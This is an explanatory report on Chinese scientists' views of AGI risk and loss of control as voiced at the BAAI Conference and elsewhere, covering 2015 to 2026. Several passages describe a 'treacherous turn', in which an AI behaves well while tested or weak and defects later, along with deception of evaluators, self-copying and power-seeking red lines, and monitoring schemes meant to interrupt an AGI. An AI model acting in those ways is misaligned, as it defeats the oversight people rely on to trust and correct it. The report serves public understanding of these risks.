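# Chinese scientists on the risks of artificial general intelligence at the BAAI Conference

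## The conference, its main speakers and their views before 2023

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute backed by the Chinese state. Since 2019 it has held a large annual research conference, the BAAI Conference (智源大会), which now takes place every June. Most of the programme is about building better AI, but some sessions have dealt with whether humans could control systems at least as capable as themselves, including a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment on 10 June 2023. Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, three senior figures in Chinese AI, have all discussed this question at the conference and elsewhere. Foreign analysts use their remarks to judge how seriously China's elite takes the risk.

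### BAAI and its conference

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the government of Haidian, a district of the city, set up BAAI in November 2018. They had support from the national science ministry, from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Peking University noted in its report of the opening that the city and district also direct and support the academy. Some of the early money went directly to researchers. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported grants of more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) a year for each scientist, with 100 scientists to be added every year until 2021.

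In an interview summarised by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab (2025), Huang described BAAI's task as doing work that universities cannot do and companies would rather not do. The best-known result is Wudao, an early Chinese large language model. Several of the people who built it now run prominent start-ups, according to *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (Jiang, 2024). From the start, the academy's ambitions went beyond language models. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a Georgetown University study (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), describes its purpose as joining neuroscience, cognitive science and computing on the way to "strong artificial intelligence" and "super-brain" systems. BAAI was thus aiming at human-level AI well before that became a common goal for research institutes, which makes its leaders' worries about such AI more interesting than those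 of outsiders.

The first conference, in 2019, drew 1,500 people. The eighth opened on 12 June 2026 with more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million watching online, according to a BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026). Fourteen winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, have spoken at the conference over the years. The release lists AI safety as one of about seven themes, alongside world models (AI that predicts how the physical world will behave), AI agents, robotics, education, the economics of AI services and new computing hardware. The list doesn't show how much time each theme received, but the conference is a showcase for Chinese AI research as a whole, including safety.

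### The three speakers

Huang Tiejun is a professor of computer science at Peking University. He was BAAI's first dean, later its president, and now chairs its board. He also chaired the conference's opening ceremony in 2026. He researches machines that imitate the brain. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) reviewed the ideas and architecture behind such machines in *Brain-like Machine*, starting from what they saw as the theoretical limits of classical computers. This background helps explain why his writing tends to describe AGI as coming from a copy of the brain rather than from a better chatbot. His link to government is through BAAI, which the city of Beijing founded and supports.

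Zhang Hongjiang comes from industry. He joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995, returned to China four years later to help build up Microsoft's business there, and rose to chief technology officer. In 2017 he joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm with stakes in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the carmaker Li Auto. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) describes this career and lists him as a founding chairman of BAAI. An investor has reasons to want AI to advance quickly, so a warning from Zhang runs somewhat against his commercial interest.

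Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, has the greatest scientific prestige of the three. He also has a semi-official role. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) both place him in the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that represents China in AI safety talks abroad and advises the government at home. The association's leaders have credibly claimed the government's support, though Carnegie's researchers could not establish its exact relationship to the government. Yao's award and his position in the association give him a hearing that an ordinary professor would not get, though they do not make him a spokesman for the state.

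### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at human level, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, limit or stop a system. A system with slightly wrong goals is a nuisance while people can still switch it off, but it could be catastrophic once they cannot.

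Writers define AGI and superintelligence differently. In Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treats AGI as a tool with very broad uses and superintelligence as something close to a living being that would develop its own consciousness. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, has used "AGI" for AI more intelligent than humans, which others would call superintelligence. A forecast of "AGI in twenty years" can therefore mean quite different things.

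Hannas and Chang's group argued that the usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, means "general artificial intelligence", a broadly capable AI that need not resemble a human mind. They thought this wording spared Chinese researchers the confusion about consciousness that surrounds "AGI" in English. That may be true of most of the hundreds of documents they examined, but Huang's best-known paper on the subject uses another phrase, 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), and includes consciousness in the definition.

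The word *anquan* (安全) causes more trouble than any of these, because it means both "safety" (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protection from deliberate attack). In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge, the 人工智能安全承诺, whose title can be translated as either "AI *safety* commitments" or "AI *security* commitments". Readers of the first translation will expect promises that the models will not harm people or escape control, while readers of the second will expect protection against hackers and data leaks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites this pledge as a case where Western observers imagined that China's concerns were converging with their own. The companies may not have meant only security, but the word alone is not enough to establish what a Chinese speaker is worried about, so one has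 to look at the dangers the speaker describes.

### Huang's "superbrain" essay of 2015

Almost everything known about the three men's views on AGI risk before June 2023 comes from Huang. The earliest item is a 2015 article on the possibility of a "superbrain", a machine intelligence that could match or surpass the human brain. The only available account of the article is in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language essay on Huang and two of his peers.

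Huang argued that the brain is a physical object and saw no fundamental barrier to approximating it in hardware or simulation. He expected such a machine to surpass the brain because it would have several advantages. Electronic components can be faster and smaller than neurons, and many sensors are already more precise than eyes and ears. The amount of data for machine learning keeps growing. A machine can also run without rest or a natural lifespan, cooperate with other machines at any scale, and improve its own design, with each improved version able to improve itself again. This recursive self-improvement is also central to Western arguments that AI could escape human control.

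Huang thought that, given exponential progress in technology, people would know within ten years, by 2025, whether machines could surpass humans. He expected AGI itself around 2045, on analogue hardware.

Huang's hopefulness stands out today. He expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and he looked forward to humans transcending their physical limits and merging into the machine's further evolution. His hope depends on the assumption that greater intelligence brings a better character. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before, rejected that assumption. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might pursue something worthless or terrible. Huang admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels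 or devils". He closed with a Classical Chinese version of Alan Turing's line that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done.

### The 2021 paper on AGI risks

Six years later, the optimism had mostly gone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, would by default end in catastrophe. The seven authors included Huang and Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Lab, a large government laboratory in Shenzhen. The paper appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, in a series on national strategy for AI safety and self-reliance, so its readers were engineers and policy advisers in China rather than a foreign public. "Security" in the English title again translates *anquan*, and the paper clearly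 covers both safety and security.

Liu and colleagues traced the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If people cannot explain how a system works, they cannot confirm that it is pursuing the objective they gave it. A doctor using a brain-like diagnostic machine could say how often it had been right, but not what it had taken into account in the case at hand.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are familiar engineering failures: a European rocket lost because a number was too large for its hardware to store, and the Wall Street "flash crash", which the authors put down to a wrong assumption in software. Hackers belong here too.
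- **Uncontrollable "consciousness".** Humans can control the first version of a self-developing agent. The agent may then write the rules for its own further evolution, more efficiently than people could, and move beyond their understanding.

The paper borrows Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys while it is weak and stops obeying once it is strong enough. It compares humans and AGI to an employer and an agent, except that this agent can work out when good behaviour is to its advantage. Good conduct in early tests is therefore poor evidence of good conduct later. Evaluators of AI systems still struggle with this problem, which the paper presented to a Chinese technical audience a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

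They proposed countermeasures for both the research and use of AGI. During research, they wanted more work on interpretability and common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and safeguards. They also proposed hand-written rules to restrict what an AGI may do and a monitoring system to interrupt it when its actions departed from human values. For the period of use, they again drew on Bostrom, listing ways to give the machine suitable motives in advance. Developers can write the rules or goals down directly, though a machine told to "make people smile" might stimulate their facial muscles. They can also limit the scope of the machine's goals, start from an agent with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the machine works out the right standards for itself. They acknowledged that each of these methods has problems. They also called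 for international cooperation and said that Chinese academia and industry paid too little attention to the *anquan* of AGI.

The paper is a respectable survey of the problem, but its plan is hard to follow. It recommended building AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because this would make models easier to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that one general learning mechanism could just as well be more abstract than many narrow ones, and so harder to interpret. Meta-learning was also supposed to help develop human-like consciousness, an odd aim in a paper that counts consciousness among the dangers. The meaning of "consciousness" seems to shift in the paper from a capacity for efficient learning to something like awareness combined with a will to evade control.

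The treatment of human values has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues called it feasible to instil them with evolutionary algorithms, which would generate rules at random, score them and keep the best. But whoever writes the scoring function must already know how to express human values to a machine, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. A paragraph later they said that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely hard and would require emulating a whole brain. Their proposals for control rely on watching behaviour, which is in some tension with their own warning about testing, because a system capable of a treacherous turn would behave well for as long as it was being watched. Monitoring with the power to interrupt is better than a one-off test, but they do not explain how it would catch such a system in time.

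Huang was the sixth of seven authors, so it is uncertain how much of this was his own view. But he had put his name to the argument about loss of control two years before the 2023 forum, in a Chinese-language paper for domestic readers. The argument's framework is mostly Western, and its distinctive part, the faith in brain emulation, is the part closest to Huang's research.

### The conferences of 2019 to 2022

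The early BAAI conferences offer much less on AGI risk. The 2019 programme included discussions of AI ethics and governance, and BAAI had already published a set of ethics principles that year. An anonymous attendee wrote up the event for the ChinAI newsletter, with extracts from the opening speeches by a vice minister of science, a vice mayor of Beijing, Huang and Gao. Huang reviewed the academy's first year and said he wanted younger scholars, pointing out that Turing and Gödel had done groundbreaking work at 24. The attendee's main conclusions were about talent, computing power and China's dependence on American software, and did not include long-term risk from AGI. Jeffrey Ding, who runs the newsletter, doubted that BAAI was adding much to leading technical research, but exempted its work on ethics and safety from that criticism.

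Searches found no programme or transcript for the 2020, 2021 or 2022 conferences, so it is unknown whether any speaker in those years discussed losing control of AI. The 2021 paper had no connection with the conference, so it is not evidence of what speakers said there.

### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Huang signed it, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the only source found for his signature. If so, he had gone further than in 2021, when Liu and colleagues wanted safeguards to be developed alongside AGI and wrote of designing a "controlled intelligence explosion", but did not call for a halt. The letter's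 request applied to Chinese laboratories, including BAAI, as well as American ones.

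## The June 2023 forum on AI safety and alignment

On 10 June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter, the BAAI Conference devoted a full day to the problem that had prompted the letter. Its AI Safety and Alignment Forum included both senior Chinese scientists and some of the best-known Western researchers who worry about AI. Long extracts survive from several of the foreign speakers at the conference, but accounts of the Chinese contributions to the forum range from a single sentence to a few paragraphs.

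### Organisers, speakers and audience

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, co-hosted and moderated the forum, so its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, is an organiser's account. It lists speakers from institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI.

According to the advance programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would open the day at 9 a.m. with a speech and a question session. A dialogue between Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, would follow. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, would close the forum at 4:40 p.m. The programme also listed Zhang Hongjiang, Concordia's founder Xie Minxi and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The topics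 included safety research on Chinese language models and ways to make large models pursue the "correct" goals, so the organisers were presenting alignment as work for Chinese laboratories as well as a theme for famous visitors.

Altman appeared by video to loud applause in a packed auditorium, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Longport also advertised a live stream on Weibo and WeChat, China's main social media platforms, which would have reached an audience well beyond the specialists in the room.

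Government officials attended the conference, though perhaps not the forum. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) notes that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening ceremony. Wu spoke about the technology's promise and suggested that ChatGPT would usher in a "new industrial revolution", according to the summary in *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Later that year he led China's delegation to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. His speech at the conference shows that the ministry supported the event, but not that it agreed with the warnings at the forum.

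### Huang's question about control

Huang Tiejun spoke about the difficulty of controlling an entity that has surpassed human intelligence. Concordia AI summarizes his conclusion in one sentence, saying that the debate cannot end because people understand too little about how to make AI safe. Searches found no transcript in Chinese or English, so it is unknown what examples he gave or whether he sorted possible AI systems into cases.

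*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that Huang classified risks on another occasion, but it doesn't give the venue. He contrasted sudden dangers that everyone notices at once, like the first atomic bomb, with slow ones that are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertilisers. He put low-quality text from language models in the slow group. His distinction is about how quickly people notice a danger and doesn't address whether they can control it.

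According to Concordia's summary, the argument at the forum was that an AI system may come to exceed human intelligence, that humans would find such a system hard to control, and that they know very little about how to make it safe. On this argument, nobody is justified in calling the matter settled.

This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute. It rules out confident promises that engineers will manage superintelligence when it arrives, as well as confident claims that control is impossible, since not knowing how to do something doesn't prove that it can't be done. Huang's argument doesn't justify pessimism without some further reason to expect failure.

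In his closing speech, Hinton said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one. This is weak evidence that people could not control a much more intelligent AI, since the known cases are few and involve creatures that evolved to compete. Hinton himself said that AI systems, because people build them, might lack the aggressive goals of evolved creatures.

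Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist whose institute organised the pause letter, had suggested a way round the difficulty the day before. According to rough live captions published by the Chinese technology site PingWest (2023), Tegmark pointed out that checking a proof is much easier than discovering one. A superintelligent machine could therefore write a proof that a program will behave as intended, and humans could check it with a short program that they fully understood. They would run only the software that passed. If this worked, it would answer Huang's question, because the weaker party would not need to match the stronger one's intelligence. But someone would still have to state exactly what "as intended" means, and Huang and his co-authors had already run into that problem in their 2021 paper when they tried to explain how to instil human values.

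While the question is open, Huang's argument supports caution only if a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse. In that case, developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. Tegmark argued for this by comparing AI to medicine, where a company must persuade government experts that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Concordia's sentence does not show whether Huang made this further argument at the forum, but his signature on the pause letter suggests that he accepted something like it. *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI* (Knight, 2023) is a second source for that signature. Zhang Hongjiang told Knight, a journalist, that several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed the letter.

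Signing committed a Chinese laboratory to fairly little, however. Tegmark told the Beijing audience that the letter would "mainly be a pause for some Western companies right now", given its GPT-4 threshold. After the opening ceremony of the same conference, Huang himself announced WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models that included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). According to Synced, he said that no single institution or company has a monopoly on large models, and that organisations and countries urgently need to build the underlying algorithms together.

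Openly releasing models of that size was consistent with Huang's worry about human control, because they posed no obvious risk of escaping it. Altman also said in his speech that OpenAI would open-source more of its models as part of its safety efforts, according to Business Standard (2023). But a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, so open release becomes harder to reconcile with Huang's worry as models become stronger. BAAI also launched FlagEval, a testing platform with more than 84,000 questions, but its three headline measures of accuracy, efficiency and robustness would not show whether a model was likely to resist correction.

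### Yao and Russell on agreement before AGI

In his conversation with Russell, Andrew Yao said that humans need to solve their own problems before they consider how to control AI. He described the present as an important window in which people should reach a consensus and build a structure for governing AI, before anyone creates AGI or an arms race begins. The fullest account of the conversation is Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), which uses Yao's Chinese name and survives in a clumsy English translation.

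These two claims are in tension. Human conflicts are very old, and if people must settle them first, the window for controlling AI will close long before they finish. Yao's position makes more sense if he meant only that control techniques are of limited use while the people who have them want to harm one another. On that reading, governments could remain rivals as long as they agreed enough to govern AI jointly.

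Yao asked how to prevent people from building powerful machines that sacrifice others for their makers' personal goals. "We should not assume that machines are fair," he said. He suggested that a machine might try to change human behaviour, then corrected himself, saying that its owners might want to change how other people behave and might hide this intention behind complicated programs.

This danger is misuse rather than loss of control. In Yao's example the system does exactly what its owner wants and harms other people, whereas a system that humans have lost control of no longer does what anybody wants. Better alignment helps with loss of control but can make misuse worse, because a reliably obedient machine is a better tool for manipulation. Yao's machine would pass a safety test that measured only whether a system follows its developer's instructions. Tegmark had made the same distinction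 in his talk, between getting an AI to do what its owner wants and giving owners good incentives.

Concordia AI's summary suggests that Yao and Russell discussed an alternative, in which AI decisions would reflect everyone's interests and not just the owner's. That would deal with misuse in principle, but people would still have to decide how to weigh the interests of those who disagree. This may be another reason Yao thought humans had work of their own to do first.

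Russell was more worried that humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs because of humans. He said that developers of large language models do not understand what happens inside them, whereas aircraft engineers can explain how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air. He also complained that technology companies had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk.

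Yao spoke of an arms race that had not yet begun, while Russell described commercial competition that was already under way with almost no restraint. If Russell was right, there was less time to act than Yao's remarks suggested, since competing companies could produce AGI before governments had agreed on anything. The governance structure Yao proposed could still restrict manipulation by the owners of AI systems and ease the pressure to release those systems before anyone knows how to control them.

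### Zhang Hongjiang and other Chinese voices

The advance programme listed Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, and Altman answered questions after his speech. Neither Longport nor Synced says who asked the questions, so an on-stage exchange between Zhang and Altman remains unconfirmed.

Zhang's views from that week come instead from his interview with Knight for an American technology magazine. He said that Chinese researchers, too, were deeply concerned about the new capabilities emerging in AI, and that Altman was "doing humankind a service" by touring the world to talk to governments. BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks, he said, but there would now "definitely" be more work on alignment. He added, however, that "smarter models can actually make things safer."

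Zhang's point has some merit. A more capable model may understand better what a user means, and it can help people check the work of other models. Altman recommended research on that kind of assistance, known as scalable oversight, in his speech to the forum. But Zhang's point is reassuring only if the smarter model is also trustworthy. Hinton's greatest fear about superintelligent systems was that they would become extremely good at deceiving people, and people could not rely on such a system to check other models. If safety improves with capability, a pause in development would slow progress on safety as well as commercial progress. That conclusion may be right, even though it is convenient for an investor in technology companies.

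Two other Chinese scientists spoke on the opening day, in conversations recorded in PingWest's captions. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, interviewed Tegmark. He asked whether the gap between the wisdom to invent new technology and the wisdom to control it had grown since 2017, and Tegmark thought it had. Zhang Yaqin ended by calling it "timely" and "necessary" to put very powerful AI under control, a clearer endorsement than anything on record from Zhang Hongjiang that week.

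Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, questioned Yann LeCun, who gave the conference's most forceful dissent.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the conference by video that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence. He said current systems had no real understanding of the physical world and could not properly reason or plan. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while engineers with far more data had yet to build a completely reliable self-driving car.

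LeCun also made a mathematical argument against language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% after 100 tokens and almost zero after 1,000. He thought nobody could fix this flaw, and predicted that within five years no sensible person would be using such models.

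The formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, but a model can correct one a few lines later. Contrary to the prediction, language models have also become far better at long chains of reasoning since 2023. Tegmark already had a counterexample to the claim that they have no knowledge of the world behind their text. Researchers had trained a model only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the eight-by-eight board and the pieces on it.

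LeCun wanted to replace language models with systems that would predict the results of their actions and choose the actions with the lowest "cost". Engineers would permanently build in some of these costs as safety guardrails. Zhu began to ask about a reader's worry, posted online, that this part of the system might not work as specified, but the video froze before he could finish. LeCun replied that designing the costs would take careful engineering but was "eminently doable", and that a single mistake would not let an AI escape and take over the world. Zhu said he agreed.

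LeCun compared superintelligence to the turbojet. An engineer in 1930 could not have said how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented it, yet decades of work have made jet engines extremely reliable. LeCun argued that it was therefore premature to claim that superintelligent systems could not be safe. This is logically compatible with Huang's conclusion, since both men started from how little anyone knows, but they differed over what to expect. Jet engines became safe partly because engineers could study failures and try again, whereas a "treacherous turn" of the kind described as a risk in the 2021 paper might become apparent only when it was too late to do so.

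LeCun's optimism also depended on his expectation that the field would abandon the current kind of language model. If future superintelligence were built on such models, he said, "of course we should be scared because those systems are not controllable". His argument has become less reassuring as language models have become more capable.

### Timelines and governance

The speakers' forecasts differed widely. Altman expected AI to surpass human expertise in nearly every field within ten years, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). Hinton thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to believe. LeCun expected even his own design to take a long time, and Russell called language models one piece of a puzzle whose other pieces were unknown.

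No account of the forum gives a date for AGI from Yao, Zhang Hongjiang or Huang. In other remarks in 2023, Huang said that AI already exceeded humans in some narrow respects, such as the breadth of a language model's general knowledge, but his forecast for AGI seems to have stayed near 2045. That is more than a decade later than Altman's date for something similar, so Huang's concern about control evidently did not depend on AGI being close.

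There was more agreement on governance, at least in general terms. Altman called for international standards and for ways to verify that countries were developing powerful systems safely, citing the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent. He also asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment. Yao, too, called for a governance structure before AGI. As reported, neither proposal specified who would inspect whom or what would happen to a country that refused.

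China's state press welcomed this part of the discussion. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) described the wish for safe and controllable AI as a "general global sentiment". Global Times linked the call for cooperation to American restrictions on chip exports. It quoted Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who thought geopolitical tension would make international rules hard to agree on but expected some cooperation in particular areas. Supporting cooperation on AI risk was thus also a way to criticise American policy, and it is hard to tell from such coverage how much of the support reflected worry about the technology.

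Better evidence of Yao's and Zhang Hongjiang's views comes from outside the conference. In October 2023, Yao, Russell, Zhang Yaqin and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park in England. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin's institute, lists both Yao and Zhang Hongjiang among the signatories of the resulting statement. The statement called coordinated global action essential to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity, and asked governments to guard against malicious actors and curb reckless competition. This was a stronger warning than any Zhang Hongjiang gave Knight in June.

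## How positions developed from 2024 to 2026

The scientists who had met at Ditchley Park in October 2023 held their second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. This time they were more specific. Their joint statement set out five red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
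- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Hongjiang were among the Chinese signatories. By signing, Zhang Hongjiang took a firmer position than the one he had given Knight nine months earlier.

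The lines on weapons and cyberattacks deal largely with misuse, Yao's main worry in 2023. Those on self-copying and power-seeking deal with loss of control. The line on deception supports all the others, because evaluators can check whether a system crosses them only if it doesn't hide what it can do. Nobody enforces the list, so scientists risked little by signing it, but readers can compare what Chinese speakers said later against it.

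### The 2024 conference and Huang's twenty-year forecast

Three months later, start-ups dominated the BAAI Conference. National Business Daily's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续* (2026) ("The 'AI gala' changes its stars again"), a review of four years of the event, describes Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton as the stars of 2023 and the founders and technical chiefs of Chinese language-model companies as the stars of 2024. These companies, which included Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Baidu, were then competing fiercely for business. Fans surrounded Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, so many times after his panel that staff had to help him leave. The article is a business newspaper's view of the main stage, so it doesn't establish how much speakers said about safety in the specialist forums.

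In 2024 Huang Tiejun also predicted that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do, be capable of anything humans can do, and work orders of magnitude faster. "What will be left for us to do?" he asked, a worry about human purpose rather than about whether people can stop a machine. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes these remarks without naming the venue. His forecast points to about 2044, almost exactly the date he had given in 2015.

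### The 2025 conference and Huang's shields

The seventh conference opened on 6 June 2025 with a speech by Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, who promised to speed up disruptive technologies, bring AI into more industries and make the city a global centre for open-source sharing. The official summary in Beijing Daily, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025), does not mention risk. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), and Yoshua Bengio, who had convened the safety dialogues with Yao, gave the keynotes. The main stage therefore still included a scientist who took loss of control seriously. But the crowd's favourite that year was Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, and robots fought and danced at the main forum, as National Business Daily recalled.

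In a mid-2025 interview, Huang was asked whether it was contradictory to push for both AI capability and safety. The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for "spear" and "shield", and Huang replied that society should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

This is good advice when the attacker and the defender are different people. If criminals use AI to find holes in software, defenders can use AI to find and close the same holes first. The advice is harder to apply to the problem Huang had raised in 2023, because there the AI itself is the attacker. People would have to build defences against something more intelligent than themselves, or ask another AI to build them and then decide whether to trust it.

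Huang had not repudiated the pause letter, and in the same interview he credited it for OpenAI still not having released GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Supporting a short pause is compatible with wanting stronger defences if the pause buys time to build them, but Huang now said he preferred to speed up defence rather than slow capabilities. On another occasion he called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. BAAI itself has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the same essay.

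### Yao on theoretical guarantees

Yao expressed more urgency in July 2025, when he spoke to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That event is separate from the BAAI Conference and larger, with an international audience of officials and companies. Yao said that the era of AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, and that safety was becoming more critical because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

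Yao made his name in the field where such guarantees come from. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order, including lists nobody has tried. Nobody can prove that a large language model will always behave well. Developers can only test it on examples, which proves much less. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. An AI agent that takes a million actions could still fail nearly a thousand times. Even this assurance assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it is being tested. The "treacherous turn" in the 2021 paper would break the second assumption.

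Yao's remarks were milder than the headline. He attributed the argument that humans might be unable to control AGI to "several experts" rather than making it himself. He gave no date for AGI, so his "faster than anticipated" can't be compared with Huang's 20 years. He also said that people could enjoy better lives as long as they got safety governance right, and praised the advantages of Shanghai, where he was a guest, as a centre for it. His view of the time available had changed since 2023, when he described a window for reaching agreement before AGI. He now thought AGI was approaching faster than people had expected.

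He also remained concerned about misuse. In April 2026 he joined Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the dialogues, on preventing AI-driven attacks from doing widespread harm. The participants warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They called on governments to work together against both this threat and the spread of biological misuse. Their statement was narrower than the Beijing red lines and concerned a more immediate threat.

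### Huang's claim that AGI already exists

In early 2026, Huang appeared to bring his timeline forward by almost two decades when he said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". He was speaking to *The Intellectual*, a Chinese outlet that covers science, about BAAI's paper on Emu3, which *Nature* had just published. Emu3 handles text, images and video by predicting the next token in a sequence. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* gives the interview in English.

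His claim rested on a particular definition of AGI. He said the people who coined the term in the 1990s assumed that AGI must have self-awareness, and that by this definition nobody has achieved it, or at least the question is open. But if AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as humans do, he said, "then I believe we already have it." He said today's models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and are more capable than many humans.

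Leaving out self-awareness explains the difference from the 2021 paper, which had made consciousness part of strong AI. It doesn't explain the difference from the 2024 forecast, which described only what AI would perceive and do. Between 2024 and 2026 the standard fell in other ways. "Anything humans can do" became "a wide variety of tasks", and human-like perception of the world and enormous speed dropped out. His forecasts look more consistent when set out with what he was forecasting:

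| When Huang spoke | What he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AGI on analogue hardware, through imitation of the brain | Around 2045 |
| 2024 | AI that perceives like humans, can do anything they can and is far faster | Within 20 years |
| Early 2026 | A system that does a wide variety of tasks | Already here "to a certain extent" |
| Early 2026 | AGI with self-awareness | Not yet, or an open question |
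| June 2026 | Robots as good as people at everyday physical work | In two or three years |

The last row comes from a press interview at the June conference, published in Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun"). It suggests that Huang's forecast did become shorter in part, since everyday physical work is a large share of what he had put up to 20 years away in 2024. However, he said that he meant the common sense of a person doing a physical job, not the abilities of a scientist, and that work on a truly general robot brain has "no end point". Most of the apparent jump from 2044 to the present is therefore due to differing definitions, and some is due to a shorter forecast for robots. He gave no new date in 2026 for the whole of what he had forecast in 2024.

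His view of how AGI would be reached had changed more clearly. In 2015 he expected it to come from imitating the brain. He now said the path to AGI was next-token prediction combined with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The interview's headline was "the path to AGI has been found".

### Does anyone need to understand the machine first?

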